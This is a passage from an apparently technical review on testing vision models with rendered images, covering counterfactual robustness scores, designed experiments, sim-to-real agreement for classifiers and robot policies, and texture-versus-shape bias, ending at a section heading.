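A model that fails on most renders from the start has little accuracy to lose, which makes it hard to compare with a better one. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022), dealt with this by ignoring the scenes that a model gets wrong under good conditions. They choose an easy reference setting, such as an object seen from a 45-degree angle, and keep only the scenes in which the model is right. They then change one factor and count how many of the right answers survive. If S is the set of scenes that the model gets right at the reference setting, the score at a new setting θ is

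C(θ) = (number of scenes in S that the model still gets right at θ) / (number of scenes in S)

A score of 0.8 means the model kept four in five of its correct answers. The scenes come from the researchers' Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), which has 272,000 images of 92 objects in a virtual kitchen. They turned and shrank each object, moved the camera around and above it, and slid another object in front of it, all under 27 kinds of lighting. The design is a compromise between the two *PUG* designs because it combines each factor with lighting and the choice of object, but does not combine, for example, small size with an odd angle.

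Ruiz and colleagues used NVD to compare Swin with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, which processes an image by passing small filters over it. They tested five pairs of models, each matched for similar size and ImageNet accuracy, though the paired models differed in average accuracy on the renders. In three pairs, ConvNeXt kept many more of its correct answers as the objects shrank, and in the other two there was little difference. ConvNeXt also did better when the camera looked straight down, where the best model kept about 73% of its correct answers. Swin did slightly better when another object blocked the view.

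The researchers also tried to separate the effect of light from that of pose. Circling the object with the camera changes both, because a window lights the kitchen from one side, so they repeated the test with a fixed camera and turned the object instead. ConvNeXt's lead was smaller in this version, which they took as a sign that it also copes better with changes in light. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because circling the object also changes the background.

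The score is hard to compare across models because each model has a different set S of scenes that it got right at first. Suppose that model A gets 60 easy scenes and 30 hard ones right, while model B gets only the 60 easy ones. After the object turns, both models are still right on 54 of the easy scenes, and A is also right on 15 of the hard ones. A's score is 69 / 90 = 77%, and B's is 54 / 60 = 90%. B looks more robust, although A did as well on the easy scenes and was also right on 15 hard ones. Scoring both models only on the scenes that both got right at first would fix this but would discard some data.

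For the largest models, the effect is probably small. In Ruiz and colleagues' tests with objects at full size, ConvNeXt had the correct label among its top five on 93.8% of the images and Swin on 90.5%, so their sets must have overlapped a lot. Where the sets differ, ConvNeXt's probably contains more of the hard scenes, which would lower its score. ConvNeXt's lead on size and viewpoint is therefore unlikely to be an artefact, but Swin's small lead on blocked views could be partly an artefact.

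Follow-up experiments in Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* also cast doubt on that lead. A newer version of Swin behaved almost identically to the original when something blocked the view, yet the researchers describe the newer version as less robust than ConvNeXt. The two results are hard to reconcile.

The researchers also calculated a version of the score that counts every prediction that stays the same, whether right or wrong. ConvNeXt's answers were less stable than Swin's, and some of its wrong answers became right when a red die or a stone bookend came into view. A score based only on correct answers would not include these changes. The researchers suggest that ConvNeXt gives more weight to nearby objects. This may be true, but the dice and bookends weren't placed to test a particular cue, and the result doesn't show how ConvNeXt used them.

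Another reason for using five labels per image is that the objects stand on a dining table, and "dining table" is an ImageNet class. A model that answers "dining table" first is right about the picture, but a test that counted only the first answer would record a failure to recognise the mug.

### Designing the experiment

Long before computer rendering, agricultural researchers had too many combinations of factors to test them all, and statisticians developed ways to choose a small but informative subset. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies these methods to vision models. Its procedure, SDRS, renders a planned set of scenes, measures how strongly the model's errors depend on each factor, and then specifies new training images.

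With five factors and two settings each, there are 32 combinations. Sarkar proposes rendering only eight. In the plan below, − and + stand for a factor's two settings:

| Run | A | B | C | D = A × B | E = A × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
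| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

The eight runs cover every combination of factors A, B and C. The setting of D is the product of the signs of A and B, and the setting of E is the product of the signs of A and C. Each factor is at + in four runs and at − in the other four, so one can estimate its effect by comparing the average results of the two groups.

This saving makes it impossible to separate D's effect from an interaction between A and B, because D's column is identical to the product of A and B. In the invented truck example, let A be the time of day (+ for night), B the pose (+ for tilted) and D the background (+ for cluttered), and suppose that the background has no effect. The cluttered runs are then the upright trucks by day and the tilted trucks at night, which average (90 + 40) / 2 = 65%. The plain runs are the upright trucks at night and the tilted trucks by day, which average 85%.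 Clutter would wrongly appear to cause a 20-point drop.

Statisticians grade such plans by their resolution. In a Resolution IV plan, no factor's own effect is mixed with an interaction between two factors. Sarkar describes the eight-run plan as Resolution IV, but the rule D = A × B makes it Resolution III, because D's own effect is mixed with the interaction between A and B. A 16-run plan would avoid this problem if it included every combination of A, B, C and D and set E = A × B × C × D. That is still half of the 32 runs needed to test every combination of the five factors, and the eight extra renders would add very little work.

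The mistake did not affect Sarkar's results, because the experiments never used the eight-run plan. They used much larger sets of 5,000 and 400 images, with a balanced mix of settings. This makes the results more reliable, but the experiments did not test the promised efficiency.

### Finding a planted shortcut

To measure how much each factor matters, Sarkar uses analysis of variance. For each factor, the program sorts the images into groups by setting and calculates

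F = (variation between the groups' average errors) / (variation of the errors within the groups)

with each kind of variation adjusted for the number of groups and images. If a factor has no effect, F should be close to 1. A larger F means that the groups differ by more than chance would explain, and a significance test, corrected for the number of factors, sets the threshold.

Sarkar then sorts the factors into two kinds of problem. A factor is a coverage gap if the model does much worse on settings that were rare or missing in its training data. It is a shortcut if there is no such gap, the factor shouldn't affect the answer, and its F is significant.

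In the first experiment, a small network learned to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart. Sarkar planted two faults in its 30,000 training images. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes appeared at only five of 40 possible angles. The audit gave these results:

| Factor | Planted fault | F before correction | F after correction | Sarkar's label |
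|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | (the right answer) | 219.7 | 8.3 | |
| Angle | only five angles in training | 45.9 | 20.3 | coverage gap |
| Size | none | 5.8 | 26.3 | none |
| Horizontal position | matches the shape | 2.1 | 1.0 | shortcut |
| Vertical position | none | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |

The audit found both faults, but the planted shortcut has an F of only 2.1, not much above the 1.5 for vertical position, where Sarkar planted nothing. This isn't bad luck. Imagine a network that uses horizontal position and nothing else. In a balanced test set, its accuracy would be:

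| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ellipse | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Heart | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Every column averages 33%, so the model's errors are equally common on the left, in the middle and on the right. An analysis of position alone would find no effect, even though position determines every answer, because the whole effect is an interaction between position and shape. Sarkar acknowledges that the method looks at one factor at a time and may need extending where interactions are strong. But a shortcut of this kind always produces an interaction, since the cue helps when it agrees with the right answer and hurts when it doesn't. A better audit would test position and shape together, or check whether the model tends to answer "square" for shapes on the left.

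The F values for size and vertical position are both significant, although neither factor should affect the answer. Under Sarkar's rule, both are shortcuts if they are not coverage gaps, yet the table of results does not label them. Calling them shortcuts would probably have been wrong too, since neither was deliberately linked to shape in the training data. Size may matter because a small heart covers few pixels and looks much like a small ellipse. The F test can give a significant result for this loss of information as well as for a shortcut.

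The F statistic also depends on the amount of data. With 5,000 images, even a slight difference between groups can be statistically significant, so a significant factor may not be important.

### What happened after the correction

Sarkar next used the audit to choose new training images, which included more angles and pairs that differed only in horizontal position. The network's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 79.0%, but the same number of images drawn at random from the full balanced set raised it to 82.4%, and another random method reached 85.1%. The audit helped explain the failure, but someone who could render any combination would have got better accuracy by training on a random mix.

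Sarkar also tried penalising the network whenever its internal representation differed between the two images of a pair. This lowered the accuracy to 75.1% and made the errors depend more on other factors, with the F for size rising from 5.8 to 26.3. The shifts were much larger in a second experiment, in which a network marked the outlines of objects in simple scenes. The F for background clutter fell from 89.8 to 9.8, while the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and the F for light intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that a network that can no longer use one cue relies more on others. Idrissi and colleagues had seen a similar side effect when training against unusual colours made a network worse at unusual poses.

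Part of the rise may occur because F divides the variation between camera angles by the variation within each angle. After the correction, the second network's regions overlapped the true ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 out of 1. When errors are that small and steady, there is little variation within each angle, so a trivial difference between angles can produce a very large F. The average error at each angle would show whether the network had become worse at any of them. Sarkar also reports F only for networks trained with the penalty, so it isn't clear whether the penalty or the new images caused the change.

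The last experiment tested whether the audit could expose a faulty generator. Sarkar wrote two programs that draw coloured shapes. All the factors were independent in the first, but in the second a "rough" drawing style also made the shape 30% larger and a "sketchy" style made it 21% smaller. With the faulty program, the F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, which is consistent with some of the effect of size being attributed to style.

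Diffusion models often change more than the user asked for, so this is a useful warning for anyone who uses one as the generator. It is less convincing as a way to detect the problem. The F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, though the fault did not involve shape, so shifts of about this size may occur for other reasons. Sarkar could recognise the change in style only by comparing the faulty program with a perfect one. Someone with only the faulty program would see an F of 7.1 for style and probably blame the model.

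## Do results on rendered images hold for photographs?

Results on renders can agree with results on photographs in three ways. A model can have the same accuracy on both, several models can come out in the same order, or changing a factor such as the light can have the same effect. In this invented example, two classifiers, A and B, look at objects lit from the front or the side:

| | A, front light | A, side light | B, front light | B, side light |
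|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Renderer 1 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Renderer 2 | 80% | 50% | 75% | 45% |

With Renderer 1, every accuracy is off by 30 points, but A still scores higher than B, and moving the lamp lowers A's accuracy by 10 points and B's by 20, as in the photographs. With Renderer 2, the accuracies under front light match the photographs exactly, and A scores higher than B under both lights. But moving the lamp lowers A's accuracy by 30 points instead of 10, so a tester would conclude that A depends on the lighting as much as B does.

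Someone choosing between classifiers mainly needs the ranking on rendered images to hold for photographs, while someone predicting how often a classifier will fail needs the accuracy to hold. Someone testing how much a model relies on a cue needs the change in its answers when the cue changes to be the same for both kinds of image. If rendering lowers all the scores equally, subtracting one score from another removes the error. The error doesn't cancel if it depends on the factor under test, as it would in a test of shadows if the renderer drew them too dark.

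### Rebuilding renders in a studio

Leclerc and colleagues tested 3DB against reality by rebuilding some of its rendered scenes. They made a virtual copy of a studio room, basing its shape and materials on reference pictures and its lighting on a high-resolution panorama. They collected eight objects with matching 3D models, including the mug from the coffee experiment. Some models came from YCB, an existing collection of everyday objects, and the researchers made others by scanning objects they had bought online. Scanners tend to record reflections as part of an object's colour, so the researchers corrected the shininess and roughness by hand.

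They rendered each object in various positions and orientations in the virtual room and ran ResNet-18 on the images. For each object they picked ten renders, five that the classifier got right and five it got wrong, and rebuilt all 80 arrangements in the real room. To match each render, they wrote a phone app that lays a faint copy of it over the camera's view. They then photographed each arrangement and ran the classifier again.

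The classifier was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of cases, or about 68 of the 80. Whether that is high depends on how much agreement would be expected by chance. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, cites John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6% correct, although forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

The studio test avoids this problem because the classifier got half of the renders wrong. Suppose its answers on the renders were unrelated to its answers on the photographs, and it got a share p of the photographs right. Its results on the two would then match for a share p of the 40 scenes it had got right as renders and 1 − p of the 40 it had got wrong, which averages 50% whatever p is. The same holds for each object separately, so the 85% agreement can't be due to some objects being easier than others.

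The figure also gives a rough effect size. If the photographs agree on a share a of the first 40 scenes and a share b of the other 40, then (a + b) / 2 = 0.85. The classifier's accuracy on the photographs is a in the first group and 1 − b in the second, a difference of

a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1 = 0.70

In the renders this difference is 100 points, because the researchers chose the scenes that way. In the photographs it is still about 70 points, which is good evidence that the position and orientation of these objects also affect the classifier in reality. Some of the 30-point drop may be due to small errors in placing the objects rather than to rendering, since such errors could have changed the classifier's answer in borderline scenes. Photographing some arrangements twice would have helped measure this.

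A 95% interval for the agreement runs from about 77% to 93% if the 80 photographs are treated as independent. They share eight objects and one room, so the true uncertainty is larger. Agreement was weaker for metallic objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. A plausible reason is that metal reflects its surroundings, so any error in the virtual room shows on its surface. But there were only ten photographs of each object, so one photograph changes an object's agreement by ten percentage points. Leclerc and colleagues call for a larger study of whether better materials would help.

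The test used one room and one ResNet-18. It can show that many of the failures 3DB finds are not artefacts, at least when they come from an object's pose, but it doesn't cover most of the other 3DB results. The room and its lighting stayed the same, so the test can't confirm the fivefold difference in accuracy between the "gray pier" and "factory yard" environments, which were downloaded panoramas with no matching photographs. It also didn't vary the objects' textures or the mug's contents. The coffee experiment used the same virtual studio, so photographing the real mug with coffee, milk and water would have been easy. A newer or larger model might also give a different result.

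### When the accuracies don't match

Before these experiments, Leclerc and colleagues checked that ResNet-18 could recognise their 3D models at all. They rendered each one in an easy pose on a white background and compared the accuracy with that on ImageNet's photographs of the same class. Here are eight of the 16 classes:

| Class | Renders | ImageNet photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
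| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% | +34.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% | +24.0 |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% | +23.3 |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% | +14.8 |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% | +13.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% | +11.6 |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% | −28.6 |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% | −66.5 |

The averages are close, at 69% for the renders and 66% for the photographs. But the typical class differs by 27 points between the two, so a tester who compared only the averages would greatly overestimate how well the renders match the photographs.

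These differences don't cleanly measure the sim-to-real gap, because the photographs and renders don't show corresponding scenes. ImageNet's photographs of bowls show many bowls, at various angles and often with food in them, while the renders show one bowl on white. The classifier may have been bad at recognising that particular bowl. The studio test gives some support to this explanation, since the bowl and the mug have the lowest accuracies in the table but were among the objects on which renders and photographs agreed best. If rendering had caused the low accuracies, results on photographs of the real mug should have disagreed more often with results on the renders. A large difference in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out agreement on the effect of a factor, although low accuracy on renders leaves fewer correct answers that changing the factor could turn wrong.

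### Comparing models that handle renders differently

The sim-to-real gap would matter less for comparisons between models if it lowered every model's score equally. Ruiz and colleagues found that it may not. Their five matched pairs of models had these accuracies on ImageNet and on NVD, the kitchen dataset:

| Model pair | ImageNet: ConvNeXt | ImageNet: Swin | NVD: ConvNeXt | NVD: Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
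| Tiny | 82.1% | 81.2% | 24.7% | 21.1% |
| Small | 83.1% | 83.2% | 27.7% | 22.1% |
| Base | 83.8% | 83.5% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Base, more training data | 85.8% | 85.2% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| Large, more training data | 86.6% | 86.3% | 43.1% | 36.3% |

ConvNeXt scored higher on the renders in all five pairs, by up to 6.8 points, although the models in each pair were within 0.9 points of each other on ImageNet. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt generalises better to simulated images, and think the most likely reason is its more modern design.

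NVD also contains many small, hidden and oddly turned objects, so part of ConvNeXt's lead could come from handling those better. But ConvNeXt was already ahead on full-size objects, where the large model led by 3.3 points in top-five accuracy, compared with 6.2 points over the whole dataset. A tester who saw only the overall scores might think ConvNeXt is more robust to pose or size than it is. This is why Ruiz and colleagues counted only the correct answers that stayed correct after a change.

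A correlation can easily miss a bias like this. Ranking the ten models by ImageNet accuracy and again by NVD accuracy gives a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order. That sounds reassuring, and the four models with more training data do come out in the same order both times. Among the other six, though, NVD puts the smallest ConvNeXt above the largest Swin, while ImageNet has it well below. (ImageNet covers many more kinds of object than NVD, so it is not a perfect yardstick either.)

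### Photographs with matching renders

The best way to measure the gap between renders and photographs is to compare many pairs that show the same arrangement. Gondal and colleagues published an early dataset of this kind, MPI3D, in 2019. It shows simple objects on a robot arm and varies the same factors in photographs and renders, so one can measure each factor's effect in both. However, the scenes are very plain and look little like the pictures that most classifiers learn from.

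Newer collections are more varied. *Digital Twin Catalog* (2025) contains detailed scans of 2,000 objects in 40 categories, along with real photographs and recordings of some of them. In driving, *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) pairs camera images with renders of the same road scenes. The two are hard to align. Even with the best method tested, the corners of the boxes around objects were off by an average of 0.565 metres. An error of that size could change what is visible close to the camera, though it hardly matters for a car far down the road.

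The driving study also gives a reason not to judge renders by how realistic they look. Standard measures of image quality compare the pixels or general appearance of two images, but a detector can give different answers for images that are similar by those measures. The researchers therefore also checked whether detectors trained on real images responded to the generated frames as they did to the real ones. An audit needs a similar check for the model under test, since a flaw that doesn't affect one model may cause errors in another.

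### Evidence from robots

Robot researchers have a strong reason to compare simulated trials with real ones, because real trials are slow. They are testing a policy, the program (now usually a neural network) that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A simulator can model friction or the arm's motors inaccurately, as well as how things look, so a poor match between simulated and real trials isn't necessarily caused by the renderer.

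In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) copied a real robot set-up in a simulator and tested three policies in both. They ran nearly 800 pairs of trials across seven tasks and five kinds of change, such as different lighting or a different object. They scored progress in stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting. Simulated and real progress correlated strongly, overall and under each kind of change (p < 0.001).

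Simulated and real progress were nearly equal, which is evidence that the changes had similar effects in the simulator and in reality. If the two are nearly equal both with and without a change, the change must affect them by similar amounts. A strong correlation under each change doesn't show this by itself. If dim light lowered every policy's score by 30 points in the simulator and 5 in reality, the correlation in dim light could still be perfect.

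They also tried to isolate the visual part of the gap by replaying the same movement in the simulator and in reality, then comparing which parts of the image one policy attended to. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1. Without the similarity between two real recordings as a baseline, it is hard to know how much of the remaining difference comes from rendering.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to comparing effects directly. It tests REALM and two other simulators, SIMPLER and VLA-Arena, with five policies and nine tasks. The researchers changed the appearance of the scene, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. For each policy they scored the damage from each kind of change as

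(best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

so the least damaging change scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. The averages over the five policies were:

| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
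| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

For nearly every policy on the real robot, changing the scene's appearance did the least harm. In SIMPLER it did more harm than changing the wording, so an audit there would have exaggerated how much the policies depend on appearance. Yet when the appearance changed, SIMPLER's ranking of the policies was the closest of the three to the real robot's, with a rank correlation of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for REALM and 0.0 for VLA-Arena. SIMPLER therefore resembled Renderer 2 in the invented example.

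These numbers are rough. A random order of five policies would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and each real success rate comes from about 45 trials. The damage scores also don't show how large the losses are, because a policy's worst change scores 1 whether the loss is 2 points or 50.

The researchers then briefly trained the policies on data from REALM before testing them in it. The average rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and the average error in the damage scores fell from 0.11 to 0.04. This training could help someone choosing between policies, although the researchers warn that too much of it hides how well a policy generalises. It is riskier in an audit because it may weaken or remove the reliance the audit is meant to detect.

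### What a correlation leaves open

Other robot studies report encouraging figures from small comparisons. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success for four policies on three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and in the real world.

Some of the newest simulators replace the renderer with a model that generates video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and finds that the generated videos rank the versions accurately. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a similar result for eight policies on a public leaderboard, with a correlation that rose with the number of trials. But as Sedlacek and colleagues point out, such models don't give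 the user fine control over settings like illumination or an object's mass, which makes them less useful for testing one factor at a time.

Viola worked out how little a correlation guarantees. Suppose that a team uses a simulator to choose the best of K policies for each task. In the worst case, given a correlation r between simulated and real success, the success rate they lose by choosing wrongly is at most

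√(K(1 − r²) / 2)

For four policies and r = 0.91, this is √(4 × 0.172 / 2) = 0.59, or 59 points. Viola examined 51 published correlations from eleven robot papers, and none was high enough to guarantee a choice within five points of the best. Even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst cases, and the usual loss will be much smaller. But a simulator can produce a high correlation by correctly predicting which tasks are hard, and that doesn't show which policy is better.

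Many robot papers also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this measure takes the largest real difference in success between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Viola shows that if the simulator ranks one of K policies clearly first for each task, the loss from choosing that policy is at most K/2 times the MMRV. In the comparison of three simulators, REALM had a correlation of 0.672 and an MMRV of 0.046 when the appearance changed. With five policies, that correlation does not guarantee any limit on the loss, but the MMRV limits it to 2.5 × 0.046 = 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points.

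Neither figure measures the effect of a factor. The mean bias error in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, doesn't either. It is the average of simulated minus real success, so it measures agreement on accuracy. Someone checking an audit would need to calculate the drop the factor causes in each setting and compare the drops.

### Correcting a simulated result with a few photographs

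Even if a renderer gets the size of an effect wrong, its results can still be useful if the tester can measure the error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. In an audit, the predictions are the results on renders:

corrected drop = average simulated drop + average of (real drop − simulated drop)

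The first average covers all the rendered scenes, and the second covers only the scenes that the tester has also photographed.

Here is an invented example. A tester renders 10,000 scenes with the lamp in front and again with it at the side, and the classifier's accuracy falls by 30 points. The tester then picks 100 of these scenes at random, builds them, and photographs each one under both lights. In a single scene, the drop is 100 points if the classifier goes from right to wrong, −100 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. Over the 100 scenes, the real drop minus the simulated drop averages −8 points, with a standard deviation of 50. The calculation is:

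1. The corrected drop is 30 − 8 = 22 points.
2. The standard error of the correction is 50 / √100 = 5 points. (The error in the simulated average is well under one point, so the tester can ignore it.)
3. The 95% interval is 22 ± 1.96 × 5, or roughly 12 to 32 points.

Moving the lamp also makes the classifier perform worse on photographs, but the drop could be anywhere from modest to severe. The interval still includes the 30-point drop measured on rendered images, so the tester can't be sure that the renderer exaggerated the effect.

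The renders helped only because the simulated drops partly predicted the real drops in individual scenes. Suppose the real drops have a standard deviation of 60 points. Without the renders, the tester would need (60 / 50)² × 100 = 144 photographed scenes for an equally narrow interval. If the simulated drops varied just as much but were uncorrelated with the real ones, the difference between the two would have a standard deviation of √(60² + 60²), or about 85 points. The correction would then give a less precise estimate than the photographs alone.

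Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found the same pattern with a real robot arm. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and ran 60 paired trials at a time, plus hundreds or thousands more in simulation alone. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a second policy, which put various objects in a box, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

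The second policy's result depended on one of the four places where the objects started. That place was harder than the others both in reality and in the simulator. When the researchers left it out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and using the simulator saved nothing, because it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the other three.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that good predictions reduce the number of real measurements needed by about R², the share of the variation in outcomes that they explain. For a correlation of 0.72, that would be a 52% reduction, about twice what Badithela and colleagues achieved. One likely reason is that their intervals are deliberately conservative, with a guarantee that holds for any sample size. The rule also becomes less reliable with fewer than 20 real measurements.

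The correction also assumes that the photographed scenes are a random sample of the rendered ones. Leclerc and colleagues chose their studio scenes to make half of them failures, so a tester couldn't put those 80 photographs straight into the formula. Badithela and colleagues couldn't get thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, so most of their extra simulated objects came from an online repository. If those objects are easier to pick up than the real ones, the corrected estimate will be too high, however many simulated trials they run.

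### Why training on varied renders doesn't validate a test

According to *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap Using Digital Twins* (2023), models trained on synthetic images often do worse on real images than models trained on real ones. Developers who train models on renders can use domain randomisation to reduce this sim-to-real gap. They give the training scenes random colours, textures, lights and camera positions, including unrealistic ones. The model then can't rely on any one look, and it may treat a photograph as just another variation.

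Training on random renders may produce a better model, but it doesn't show that a rendered test of another model is sound. An audit examines a model that someone has already trained, usually on photographs, and retraining it would produce a different model. A tester can instead randomise the test scenes to check that a result doesn't depend on one wall colour. But if the renderer draws all metal too smooth, it will do so in every scene, and the tester will need photographs of real metal to find the mistake.

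## Do networks recognise objects by texture or by shape?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on the cues that vision models rely on. The experiment, which did not use a renderer, tested what many researchers had assumed until then, that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise an object by piecing together its shape from edges and parts. Shown a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next two guesses were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

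### Cats with elephant skin

A picture like this, which combines the shape of one object class with the texture of another, is called a cue-conflict image. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made theirs with style transfer, a technique better known for repainting photographs in the style of a famous artist. The program runs two pictures through a trained network. For the cat, it records which visual features appear at which positions. For the elephant skin, it records only which features tend to occur together, wherever they are. If Fᵢ(p) is the strength of feature i at position p, this second record is

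Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

The sum runs over all positions, so it doesn't record where anything was. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features roughly match the cat's at each position and its G roughly matches the elephant skin's.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set has 1,280 images from 16 everyday categories, such as cat, clock and boat. The shapes come from 160 pictures, ten per category, and the textures from 48, three per category. The set contains about a sixth of the 7,680 possible pairings, and some source pictures appear more often than others.

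The usual score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 of these images, and its answer matches the shape in 150, the texture in 450 and neither in 400. The model's shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450) = 25%, because the 400 answers that match neither are excluded. People score about 95% and a standard ResNet-50 about 22%.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a stylised version of ImageNet, in which an object's texture no longer helps to predict its class. The same architecture learned to classify objects by shape, so its design does not make the low score unavoidable.

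### Animal skins on rendered objects

Leclerc and colleagues repeated the experiment with their rendering tool, 3DB. They took eight objects, mostly household items such as a mug, a teapot and a hammer, and covered each one in the skin of a cow, crocodile, elephant, leopard, snake, tiger or zebra. (They give the number of objects as eight but list ten.) They rendered the 56 combinations in many poses and considered only images that their ResNet-18 labelled correctly when the object had its original surface. Changing the surface cut accuracy by 90 to 95%, whichever skin they used.

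That drop is dramatic, but it doesn't show that the model followed the texture, because any wrong answer lowers accuracy. In this invented example, two classifiers look at 100 images of a mug in zebra skin, all of which they got right before the change:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "coffee mug" | 8 | 8 |
| Answers "zebra" | 80 | 2 |
| Answers something else | 12 | 90 |
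| Drop in accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Shape bias | 9% | 80% |

Classifier A follows the texture, while B just makes errors that don't match it. Accuracy can also only fall, because the test starts with images that the model classified correctly. ResNet-18 was bad at recognising the mug even in an easy pose, so some of its correct answers may have been so borderline that any new surface could have changed them.

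Rendering the objects in plain grey would have been a useful control. Leinberger's experiment with plain plastic is similar, and the new surface hardly lowered accuracy once the camera positions matched. This suggests an unfamiliar surface need not cause such a large drop in accuracy by itself, although Leinberger's models already had low accuracy.

The model's predicted classes are better evidence. Leclerc and colleagues counted its most common predictions for each skin across all objects, and for each object across all skins. The results mostly fit a model that relies on texture, which should give similar predictions for a zebra-skinned mug and a zebra-skinned hammer, but different predictions for a zebra-skinned mug and a crocodile-skinned one.

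The main exception was the pitcher, which the model most often called a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in ImageNet have such varied surfaces that the model had to learn their shape. A vase looks a lot like a pitcher, so the model was probably using shape here too, but "vase" still counts as an error and wouldn't count as a shape answer in the shape-bias formula.

The choice of skins also matters, because a zebra's coat identifies the animal almost by itself, while the glaze on a mug could belong to a plate or a tile. The experiment therefore set some of the most distinctive textures in ImageNet against fairly ordinary shapes. It shows that a strong texture can override shape, but not that the model normally recognises mugs by texture.

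### What else is in a cue-conflict image

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the original experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer copies more than texture, so a boat with the "texture" of a chair also has the chair's colours and bits of its outline. The texture also covers the background, while the shape takes up only part of the picture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

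*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) retested 86 models after removing the texture from the background, and shape bias rose substantially across the models. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain from training on stylised images, even though the networks themselves hadn't changed. But background texture can't fully explain why networks rely on texture, because in the 3DB images the texture stops at the edge of the object, and ResNet-18 still usually classified objects by their texture.

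Another problem is that people often can't tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time.

This changes how one should read the human score. Imagine a person who has no preference at all, names whichever cue they recognise, and picks at random when they recognise both. If recognising one cue doesn't depend on recognising the other, the person's answers would be:

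1. Shape: 0.78 × 0.58 + ½ × 0.78 × 0.42 = 0.62
2. Texture: 0.42 × 0.22 + ½ × 0.78 × 0.42 = 0.26

This gives a shape bias of 0.62 / 0.88, or about 70%. People actually score about 95%, so they probably do prefer shape, but their neutral point is nearer 70% than 50%. The neutral point would be below 50% for a network that recognises the textures more easily than the shapes.

Networks have trouble with these images too. The original test limits a network's answer to the 16 categories, but Kim and colleagues looked at the top answer among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the top answer from CNNs matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. About three-quarters of the answers therefore matched neither, and shape bias excludes them.

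### Removing one cue at a time

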